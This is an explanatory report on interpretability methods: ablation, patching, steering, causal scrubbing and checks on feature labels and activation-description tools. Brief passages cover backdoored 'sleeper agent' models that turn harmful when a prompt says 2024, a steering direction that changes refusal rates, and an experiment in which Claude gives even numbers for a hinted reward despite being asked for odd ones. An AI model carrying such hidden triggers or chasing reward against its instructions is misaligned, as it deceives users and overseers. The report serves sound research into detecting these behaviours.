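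Resampling always uses a value that occurs in practice, but that value may be wrong for the prompt. Suppose the model's answer should equal the component's value, which is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the loss is the squared error. Mean ablation replaces the value with 5, so the loss is always 25. Resampling gives the right value half the time and is off by 10 the other half, so the average loss is 50. The extra loss comes from giving the model false information rather than only removing information.

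### Swapping, steering and scrubbing

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a chosen prompt, usually one that differs in a single respect. Suppose the score for "are" over "is" is 3 after "The dogs" and −2 after "The dog". Researchers copy one attention head's activation from the plural run into the singular run, and the score rises from −2 to 1. The head has restored

$$\frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = 0.6$$

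of the difference. The 64 per cent reported for Pythia's plural feature is a figure of this kind. Barez and colleagues warn that the fraction can explode when the two prompts have nearly equal scores, and that it can exceed 1 or fall below 0.

Path patching replaces a component's output for only one later component, while all the others receive the original. For example, one known circuit continues repeated sequences, so that after "A B C A B" it predicts C. An early attention head copies each token's identity to the next position, so the position of C also holds the information that B came before it. A later head, at the second B, uses this information to find C. Researchers can test the connection between the two heads by changing the early head's output only in the input to the later head. If the prediction of C weakens, the direct connection contributes to it.

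Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations. One common direction is the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on matched prompts it answers. Adding or removing this direction can strongly change how often the model refuses.

In causal scrubbing, researchers test a whole hypothesis by making every swap of activations that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true, then checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, if a feature carries only grammatical number, its value after "The dogs" should be interchangeable with its value after "The lamps".

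| Method | Question | If there is an effect | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Does the output depend on this activation being there at all? | The model depends on it, possibly only as a constant | Zero works as well as the normal value on these prompts |
| Mean ablation | Does its variation matter? | The variation matters, or the mean is an abnormal value | The average is good enough on these prompts |
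| Resampling ablation | Does the value have to come from this prompt? | The model lost information or received false information | Values from other prompts work as well |
| Optimal ablation | Could any constant replace it? | No single constant does as well | Some constant is good enough |
| Activation patching | Does the difference between two prompts pass through here? | Some of it can | Another component may carry it |
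| Path patching | Does it pass directly from one component to another? | The direct connection can carry some of it | It may take an indirect route |
| Steering | Can a push in this direction change the behaviour? | It can at this strength, but the model may not normally use the direction | This push, at this place, is not enough |
| Causal scrubbing | Do swaps that should be harmless change the behaviour? | The hypothesis leaves something out | The hypothesis survives, and rivals may too |

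Researchers can also remove everything except the component to see whether it is sufficient. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, did both with an image classifier. They selected channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) by their contribution to the output. Removing about 2 per cent of the channels in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on pictures of black widow spiders and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows and little else. Selecting channels by their activity worked less well, because a very active neuron can suppress the answer rather than support it.

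Language models rarely give such clean results. According to Barez and colleagues, an identified circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour and is seldom small, necessary and sufficient at once.

### When removing one component changes nothing

Suppose two heads, A and B, both detect a plural subject, and a later neuron adds 10 to the score for "are" if it receives the signal from at least one of them. Removing either head alone leaves the score unchanged, while removing both lowers it by 10. If the neuron needs both signals instead, removing either head is enough to lower the score by 10.

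| Removed | Loss if either head is enough | Loss if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 10 |
| B alone | 0 | 10 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |

When either head is enough, removing just one changes nothing, so each looks useless, although together they account for the whole effect. Patching in the other direction reveals the redundancy, because copying A's activation from a plural run into a singular one adds the full 10. When both heads are needed, that patch adds nothing, but removing either head eliminates the whole effect. Researchers who patch in only one direction will therefore miss one of the two arrangements.

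Testing every combination is impossible. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million groups of three. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that uses the gradient to estimate the importance of every connection at once, with two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass. But the gradient captures only the effect of tiny changes. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, slightly weakening one of them makes no difference, so the method can score both at zero.

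Language models do contain such backups. Kevin Wang and his colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they removed these heads, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only about 5 per cent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. Researchers call this self-repair.

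Some self-repair comes from the final normalisation step rather than a backup component. This step rescales the residual stream, so removing one contribution makes all the others larger. Suppose a head contributes a vector of length 3 and everything else adds up to a perpendicular vector of length 4, giving a total of length 5. Dividing by the total length gives everything else a strength of 4/5 = 0.8. Without the head, its strength is 4/4 = 1, an increase of 25 per cent. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found in 2024 that this rescaling explains part of the self-repair in language models.

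Removing a component can also exaggerate its importance. Hu and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Timothy Otchy and his colleagues, in which zebra finches sang worse when a brain region was briefly silenced but recovered their song after permanent damage to it. The region normally sends signals to another area that controls song. The second area evidently needed this input to work properly in the short term, but it could recover without it.

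Ablating part of a finished model is like briefly silencing a brain region, because the remaining parameters cannot adjust. To imitate a permanent lesion, researchers would need to remove the component, train the model a little more and test it again. If performance returns quickly, the model can perform well without the component. That wouldn't show that the component did nothing before, since another part may have learned its function during the extra training. Researchers should also give an intact copy of the model the same extra training for comparison.

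Elazar and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, deleting a property from its activations, then supplying the correct value and retraining the prediction step. With parts of speech, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 97.3 per cent, which suggests that the loss of that property accounted for the damage. With grammatical relations, accuracy reached only 73.8 per cent, so the deletion had probably destroyed other information as well. These results overstate the recovery, because supplying the labels and retraining also raised an undamaged BERT's accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

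### Effects that the intervention creates

Any replacement can push a model into a state that ordinary text never produces. Effects seen in such a state, such as those of forcing the Pythia feature to a high value, may not reflect how the model normally works. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by checking that Gemma still answered "True" or "False" every time, and that removing the shared latents shortened the activation vector by only 5.7 per cent on average. These checks rule out severe damage, but a model in an abnormal state can still give well-formed answers.

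There is a trade-off between removing a property completely and leaving everything else alone. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that more powerful methods may remove more of the property but can also do more collateral damage. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both on a scale from 0 to 1, as completeness C and selectivity S, and combines them as

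$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}$$

Doing nothing is perfectly selective (S = 1) but removes nothing (C = 0), so R is 0. An intervention with C = 0.9 and S = 0.5 has an R of 0.64. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) takes its direction from the gradient of the model's output instead of from a probe. Because this method selects directions for their effect, an effect is more likely, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the direction.

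*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes interventions on two models that handle images and text. In Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction clearly affected spatial tasks more than control tasks. In one part of BAGEL, probes also found spatial information, but intervening on a single direction had no clear effect. Intervening on 16 directions together was not selective enough either, as it mainly harmed the control tasks. The researchers concluded that BAGEL's spatial information is mixed up with its general abilities, so the null result for one direction did not show that the information was missing.

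Patching a single direction can create a subspace illusion, in which an intervention succeeds through a route the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and his colleagues described the problem in 2023. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but changing it would change the output by 2 points per unit. The model therefore doesn't use this activation to choose its verb.

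Now patch the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2 from a plural run, with activation h′ = (1, 0), into a singular run, with h = (−1, 0):

$$h + (d\cdot h' - d\cdot h)\,d = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

The second entry is now 1, and the output changes by 2 points. The first entry carries the information about number and the second affects the output, but nothing connects them in the unaltered model. Patching the whole activation gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which reveals the illusion. Researchers should therefore be suspicious when patching part of an activation has a larger effect than patching all of it. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected that Makelov's definition also classifies as illusions explanations that most researchers would accept.

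Results can also depend on the prompts and the score. To alter a prompt for activation patching, researchers can add random noise to the token vectors or swap a word for a similar one. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda found that these two methods could identify different components as important. They generally prefer swapping words, because noise creates vectors that no real text would produce.

The size of an ablation's effect depends on the score used. Suppose that on one prompt an ablation reduces the right verb's logit lead over the wrong one from 6 to 3. If only these two verbs are possible, the right one's probability falls from 99.8 to 95.3 per cent, and the model still chooses it. On another prompt, the lead changes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the probability falls from 62 to 38 per cent and the model's choice changes. The first effect is three times as large in logits, but only the second changes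 the accuracy. Averaging over prompts can hide an effect entirely if a component raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others.

### What a convincing null result needs

If a component matters on one prompt in a thousand, a test on 1,000 random prompts has a 37 per cent chance of including none of those prompts. Researchers need 2,995 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Even then, an effect of 5 points on one prompt in a thousand changes the average by only 0.005 points.

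Testing more random prompts does not help if none of them includes the condition under which the component matters, as with the yeast grown only in rich medium. Barez and colleagues discuss "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally when a prompt gives the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gives 2024. Ablating the part that responds to "2024" could have no visible effect on a million prompts that don't mention that year. Researchers who report a null result should therefore state which kinds of prompt they tested, and should include prompts on which the component is unusually active.

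It should also state how large an effect must be to matter. Suppose researchers decide that a change of less than 0.1 in the loss is negligible. They ablate a component on 400 prompts and find an average change of 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.06, so they can rule out an average effect of 0.1 or more. With 25 prompts and the same average and standard deviation, the interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.21. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger test supports the claim that the average effect is negligible.

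Researchers should report a figure for rare effects alongside the average. If none of 10,000 prompts shows a change above a chosen limit, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of similar prompts would. For a model that handles a billion such prompts, up to about 300,000 could still show a change above the limit.

A test also has to be able to detect a real effect. Xun checked each instrument before collecting the main data, compared each steering effect with those of random directions of the same size, and reported the smallest effect each test could detect. Researchers can check an ablation by running it on a component they already know matters. If they are deleting a property, they should also confirm that a new probe, preferably a nonlinear one, can no longer find it.

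If removing one component changes nothing, another may have done its job. Barez and colleagues say that unchanged performance does not show that the model had no use for the information. Researchers can't remove every combination, but they should at least remove a component together with its most likely backups. These are components that respond to the same prompts, write in similar directions, or change their activity when the first is removed. In the mouse experiments described earlier, researchers likewise had to silence both sides of the brain at once.

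A well-supported claim might therefore read: "Removing this head, alone or with these four others, changes the average loss on English news prompts by less than 0.1, and changes the loss by more than 1 on fewer than 0.03 per cent of them." Experiments can establish this claim, which is much narrower than "this head does nothing".

### How many explanations pass the same tests

Several explanations may also predict a positive result equally well. For example, a network that reports whether exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Or it might check whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on. Both procedures give the right answer in all four cases, so no test of the output can distinguish them. Researchers have to look for intermediate signals, but a hidden layer may contain enough information to reconstruct those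 of either procedure.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation, and applied the standard criteria. Many circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from a proposed algorithm also left ambiguity, because several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match several parts of it.

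Causal scrubbing has a related weakness. Suppose a feature carries only grammatical number, but a researcher claims that it carries both number and whether the subject is alive. Under that claim, "dogs" is interchangeable with "cats" but not with "lamps". Every swap the claim allows preserves number, so the model's behaviour doesn't change and the claim passes, even though half of it is false. To find the mistake, researchers have to make swaps that the claim forbids, such as "dogs" for "lamps", and check whether the behaviour changes.

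Interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, test whether swapping part of a network's activity has the same effect as swapping a variable in a proposed algorithm. Researchers first need a map of which activity corresponds to which variable. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. They then fitted such maps to language models with random parameters and obtained a perfect match with an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task, which the models could not do at all.

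Causal tests can still eliminate explanations, especially when researchers fix the map in advance or require it to be linear. A linear map has less freedom to compute the answer itself, but researchers who use one assume that the model stores its variables linearly, which may be false. Barez and colleagues suspect that small test sets cause some of the false matches, since a flexible map can fit a few examples by chance. They recommend preferring simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random representations. The same comparison works for causal maps. If a method fits an untrained network as well as the trained one, its success isn't evidence of what training produced.

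## Checking a proposed label against chance and against rival labels

Ablation and patching can test a claim about what a feature does, but someone has to propose the claim first. One dictionary can hold a million latents, too many to study by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. These labels usually sound plausible, but so do many labels for features of untrained networks.

### How features get their labels

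Researchers usually label a feature by running a model over a large amount of text, collecting the passages that activate the feature most, and asking another language model what the passages have in common. In 2023, Steven Bills and his colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 this way. To score a label, they had a model use the label to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token, then compared the predictions with the real responses.

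Another test, which needs less compute, asks a model to use only the label to sort passages by whether they activate the latent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave the scoring model 50 passages that activate a latent and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share of passages sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

Labels can also come from outputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of doing this. One normalises the feature's direction v and multiplies it by the model's unembedding matrix:

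$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

The largest entries of w belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. Computing w takes a single matrix multiplication, but it ignores anything later layers do with the feature. The other method fixes the feature at a high value while the model reads random passages, and records which tokens' logits change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list of tokens into a label.

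### Triggers and effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. A label based on its inputs would be "business competition", and one based on its outputs would be "war". Together, the two labels suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

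Neuroscientists call what a neuron responds to its receptive field and what it affects its projective field. Melander and colleagues argue that explaining a unit's contribution requires both. When they grouped the channels of an image classifier by contribution instead of activity, the groups matched kinds of object more closely, especially in the middle layers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 features of Gemma-2-2B by hand, using only labels that had passed a test of each kind. The two labels were similar for 41 per cent of the features. For 23 per cent, the output label was a more general version of the input label. For another 23 per cent, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13 per cent had no clear relation.

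The researchers used steering to test whether a label described a feature's effects. They amplified the feature and two random features in turn, and a judge model had to pick the text that matched the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels based on outputs usually did better than labels based on inputs, and combining the two did best. With the best labels, the judge chose correctly only about 66 per cent of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45 to 50 per cent for features in the feed-forward layers.

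Output labels also helped researchers find inputs for "dead" latents, which had never been active on the text tried before. Prompts written using the labels and their tokens activated 62 per cent of the dead latents sampled from the residual stream, but only 9 per cent of those from the feed-forward layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token. Whether a latent counts as dead therefore depends partly on the text tested, although activity on a one-token prompt doesn't show that the latent matters in ordinary use.

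### A label that covers 90 per cent of firings

A label can also be wrong about what triggers a feature, even when it matches the feature's firings far better than chance. Suppose a text of 1,000,000 tokens contains 50,000 French tokens, and a feature labelled "French" fires on 1,000 tokens, 900 of them French. If the feature fired at random, about 50 of those tokens would be French, so 900 is 18 times what chance would produce. But the feature fires on only 900 of the 50,000 French tokens, or 1.8 per cent, so it can't be a general detector of French.

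If all 900 firings were on the word "pas", which occurs 1,200 times in the text, "the French word *pas*" would be a rival label that covers the same firings.

| Test | "French" | "The French word *pas*" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firings that the label covers | 90% | 90% |
| Share of tokens matching the label that trigger the feature | 1.8% | 75% |
| Expected score with 50 firing tokens and 50 random non-firing ones | 92.5% | 95% |
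| Expected score if the 50 non-firing tokens are all French | 45% | 94.7% |

The standard sorting task barely separates a broad label for French text from a narrower one, because random non-firing tokens are rarely French, so the broad label rarely misclassifies them. Using only French tokens as the non-firing examples makes the difference obvious. Researchers therefore need to test a label on near misses, which match the label but don't activate the feature.

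Even the better label leaves 100 firings unexplained and describes only what triggers the feature. The feature might help the model continue in French or recognise a negative sentence, or it might do nothing.

### Good labels from untrained networks

High scores need to be compared with a random baseline, as does activity in the genome. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of those models.

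The researchers used three kinds of randomised network. The first had every parameter replaced by random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained values. The second kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices but randomised everything else. The third was the model before any training. As a control, the researchers also gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so even two occurrences of "dog" had unrelated vectors.

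A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote labels for 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder. The same model then received passages with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the marks showed where the latent was active. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped across the layers, while the control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations were often similar too. In the smallest models, the randomised networks scored noticeably lower. An earlier study by Trenton Bricken and his colleagues at Anthropic also found that such scores could be used to distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

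An untrained network can score well because its input already has structure. Each token has its own vector, and most tokens are rare. Suppose the input vectors have the form x = Dz, where z is a list of features of which only a few are active, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The same few features are still active, but in new directions. An autoencoder can find them, and a labeller can correctly describe one as "the word *dog*". Heap and colleagues show with small simulations that a random network may preserve this structure or even strengthen it, but they don't settle which of these two effects explains their main result.

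They also measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference that the scores missed. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if latents there represented more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, since many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

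Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found something the model learned. They don't conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models. An untrained network can't predict text, and it has no selected-effect functions because no training has retained any of its parts. A label that scores well on an untrained network is therefore only an accurate description of what triggers the activity.

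### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. Using trained Gemma and Llama models, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions in the dictionary stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the weights that determine what activates each latent stayed random. In the third, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

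This third version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. Its labels scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and its single latents identified properties such as the topic of a news story with 0.69 accuracy, compared with 0.72. It scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a causal editing test, which involves changing one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, and checking that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same.

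However, "near random" understates how much this version can learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. Random directions are usually almost perpendicular to each other, so a restricted direction can align much more closely than a random one with whatever the autoencoder has to represent.

The fully frozen versions are a stricter comparison, and they did worse on some tests. They explained about 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent for an ordinary autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 on causal editing, compared with 0.73. But single latents with random directions could still identify properties about as well as trained ones. In a dictionary of 73,728 latents, almost any property will match some latent by chance, so such a match is weak evidence that the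 model uses the property.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a 2026 study of image models, tested measures of interpretability by comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The paper's own measures, which match latents to concepts, passed this check because their scores fell sharply in both comparisons. The paper reports that one existing measure hardly changed, and another gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones.

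### Asking a model to describe an activation

Newer methods train a language model to put activations into words, without using the dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models whose prompts contain activations in place of some tokens, along with a question such as whether the text is positive. The models are trained on questions with known answers and on predicting the words before or after the activations.

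An oracle might give a correct answer by reconstructing the original text from the activations and then reading it, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. The answer would then reveal nothing about what the model had worked out. To check for this, researchers can give the original text to a language model and ask it the same question. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) runs this check with 32 wordings of the question, for properties such as the native language of an essay's author.

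Oracles can also miss concepts that an activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words. Oracles' answers also don't come with a measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested oracles on models trained to keep a secret word. For free-text answers, the best indicator of reliability was how often the oracle gave the same answer in 20 attempts.

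Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method at Anthropic that needs no questions with known answers. One copy of the language model turns an activation h into a short description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make ĥ close to h. The quality of the match is

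$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. They had already reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after an initial stage that only taught them to summarise the preceding text, so a good part of the score requires no insight into the model's computation.

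In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a description can contain enough information to recover an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying those activations.

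The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

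Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced single claims in descriptions of Qwen-2.5-7B activations with false alternatives. The reconstruction of the activations clearly depended on only about 2 per cent of 1,517 specific claims. This is a lower bound, because in a control where a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Correcting for that would raise the figure to only roughly 7 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the general topic.

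Small artificial systems failed in a different way, with their two halves developing private codes in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own systems, where translating the descriptions into French had only a small effect.

Better evidence comes from editing a description and predicting what the model will do. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This tests causation, but adding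 anything related to mice might make "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had a plan.

A second experiment avoided that problem. The model was asked for an odd number, but a system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit never mentioned odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but note that it could represent a belief, the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer, since the edit would affect all three in the same way.

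### Agents that propose and test roles

Language models can also run the experiments themselves. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, such as computing what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The agents were given the components that mattered. For each one, they examined its activity, proposed a role, and designed and ran an intervention to test that role.

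For each of 163 components, the agents chose one of five general roles and wrote a description. They chose the right role 67 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the language model behind the agent, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common role. The descriptions scored only 0.25 to 0.59 out of 1, so an agent often identified the kind of operation a component performed but not exactly what it computed.

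Most hypotheses from the stronger models fitted their observations, and the failures came mainly in testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which designed weaker tests. Agents without a fixed procedure may skip the test. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 tasks.

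Khan and colleagues also tested three agents on a circuit of ten components that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six, while Gemini 3.1 Pro got one right and seven wrong. When a component's activity correlated with the answer, Gemini often inferred that the component caused it.

### Several dictionaries for the same activations

Even a correct label may describe a unit that another dictionary doesn't contain. Suppose a model represents "dog" as d, "cat" as c, and their plurals as d + p and c + p. A dictionary with the entries d, c and p reconstructs all four exactly. So does one with the entries d, d + p, c and c + p. The first has an entry for "plural", while the second has separate entries for "dogs" and "cats". The second needs only one active entry per word, so a penalty on active entries favours it, even if the model uses p to choose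 its verbs.

Korznikov and colleagues showed that good reconstruction can hide much larger errors. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of four common types of autoencoder explained roughly 67 per cent of the variation but found almost none of the features, and one of these found only three. The fourth type found 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type found 43 per cent and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

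Nobody has a list of a trained language model's true features to compare against. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, which reports that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that such autoencoders can still find the same subspaces. In the example above, the second dictionary has no latent for "plural", but the difference between its entries for "dogs" and "dog" is still p.

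### What a label has to predict

A label describes a function only if it predicts what changes when the feature changes. For the business feature, a suitable label would be "in passages about commercial competition, makes the word *war* more likely". Researchers could test it as follows:

- On new text, the feature should be active in passages about rival firms but mostly inactive in near misses, such as a company's annual accounts.
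- After "The two airlines are in a price", removing the feature should lower the probability of "war". It should have much less effect on the choice between "is" and "are".
- The label should predict these results better than "business" or "war" alone, and better than labels produced in the same way for random directions.
- Removing the corresponding direction found with a second dictionary should have a similar effect.

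If only the first prediction holds, the label describes what triggers the feature. If the second also holds, the feature has a causal role in producing the word "war". The other two tests then show whether the label describes that role better than rival labels do, and whether the role depends on one particular dictionary.

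## Kinds of unlabelled activity and how to tell them apart

A label such as "makes the word *war* more likely" fits only a feature that affects the network's output. If removing a piece of activity doesn't change the output, the activity may matter only on inputs that researchers did not try, another part of the network may do the same job, the activity may be left over from early training, or it may be an artifact of the tool that found it.

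### Eight kinds of activity

The classification below is this report's own and draws on four published works. *Interpretability Creationism* (Naomi Saphra, 2023), an essay in The Gradient, borrows the ideas of vestigial traits and side effects from evolutionary biology. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes units that a network can do without from units that duplicate others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes heads that are active on some kinds of text and dormant on others. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020), a philosophy paper, adds artefacts to the usual choice between signal and noise.

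| Kind | Definition | If researchers remove it | If the inputs change | If the model trains without it | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries content | Represents a property of the text that later layers use | Predictions that depend on the property get worse | Follows the property | The ability suffers unless another part learns it | Artefact |
| Regulates other activity | Changes how strongly other parts act | Many unrelated predictions shift | Follows the model's state more than the topic | Other parts are badly adjusted until something replaces it | By-product |
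| Keeps track of structure | Records position, order or grammatical links | Errors appear at particular places, whatever the topic | Changes with the arrangement of the words | Long or nested sentences suffer most | Carries content |
| Dormant | Matters only on rare inputs | Nothing happens on ordinary text | Becomes active on the right input | Only the rare ability suffers | Vestigial |
| Redundant | Duplicates what other parts do | Often nothing, until its duplicates go too | Varies along with its duplicates | Little changes | Dormant |
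| Vestigial | Has lost a role it had earlier in training | Little changes now, but more did at an early checkpoint | May still respond, without its old effect | Early prevention does harm, late prevention does not | Dormant |
| By-product of the architecture | Results from the design, not from anything it achieves | Little changes, or the disturbance itself does damage | Often stays much the same | Returns unless the design changes | Regulates other activity |
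| Artefact of the measuring tool | Exists as a unit only in the tool's description | Has no more effect than a comparable random direction | May follow the inputs closely | A different tool fails to find it, even in the same model | Carries content |

Self-repair or damage from the intervention can make any of these expectations fail. The kinds also overlap, because carrying content is a role, dormancy concerns when a part matters, and "vestigial" describes its history. For example, a head could carry content about computer code and be dormant on everything else.

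### Artefacts

An artefact is a pattern that the processing method introduces, and it can still be useful for prediction. One of Buckner's examples is a lens flare in a photograph, which shows where the light came from although the scene contained no floating discs. Another is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sudden jump in a signal is approximated by adding up smooth waves, the sum overshoots near the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't eliminate it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there.

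Buckner was writing about patterns in data that neural networks detect and people cannot see, not about units inside a network, but the idea also applies to sparse autoencoders. In the earlier example, the model itself combined "dog" with "plural", so the single latent for "dogs" is an artefact in Buckner's sense.

He proposes three ways to identify artefacts. Researchers can look for the step that produces them, as they did with checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, which came from how far apart the network applied its filters. They can check whether very different methods find the same thing. They can intervene, since a real feature should let them control something else.

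Each of these needs some care in a language model. Two sparse autoencoders with different random starts are not very different methods, because both favour descriptions with few active entries. Intervention is also less decisive than in Buckner's migraine example. Sunlight flickering through a particular forest used to give him a visual aura, and treating the aura would have changed nothing in the forest. But adding a latent's direction to a model's activations changes the real activations even if the latent is an artefact, so researchers have to show that the direction has an effect that comparable random directions lack.

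### Dormant heads and neurons

An attention head can switch off without any special mechanism, because its output is close to zero whenever nearly all of its attention goes to a token with a tiny value vector. Suppose a head gives 98 per cent of its attention to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.05, and the rest to tokens whose value vectors have length 1. Its output then has a length of at most 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.069. If it attended only to one of the other tokens, the length would be 1.

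Guo and colleagues showed how training produces such a head. They trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head on sequences of characters. Most characters depended only on the one before, but after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character was a copy of the one before the trigger. On trigger characters, the trained head attended to the previous character, the one to be copied. On all others, it attended mainly to the start marker, whose value vector was small, so it contributed almost nothing.

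A similar head in Llama 2 7B is active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia text. Setting its output to zero leaves the loss on Wikipedia text unchanged, so anyone who tested the head only on an encyclopaedia would conclude that it does nothing.

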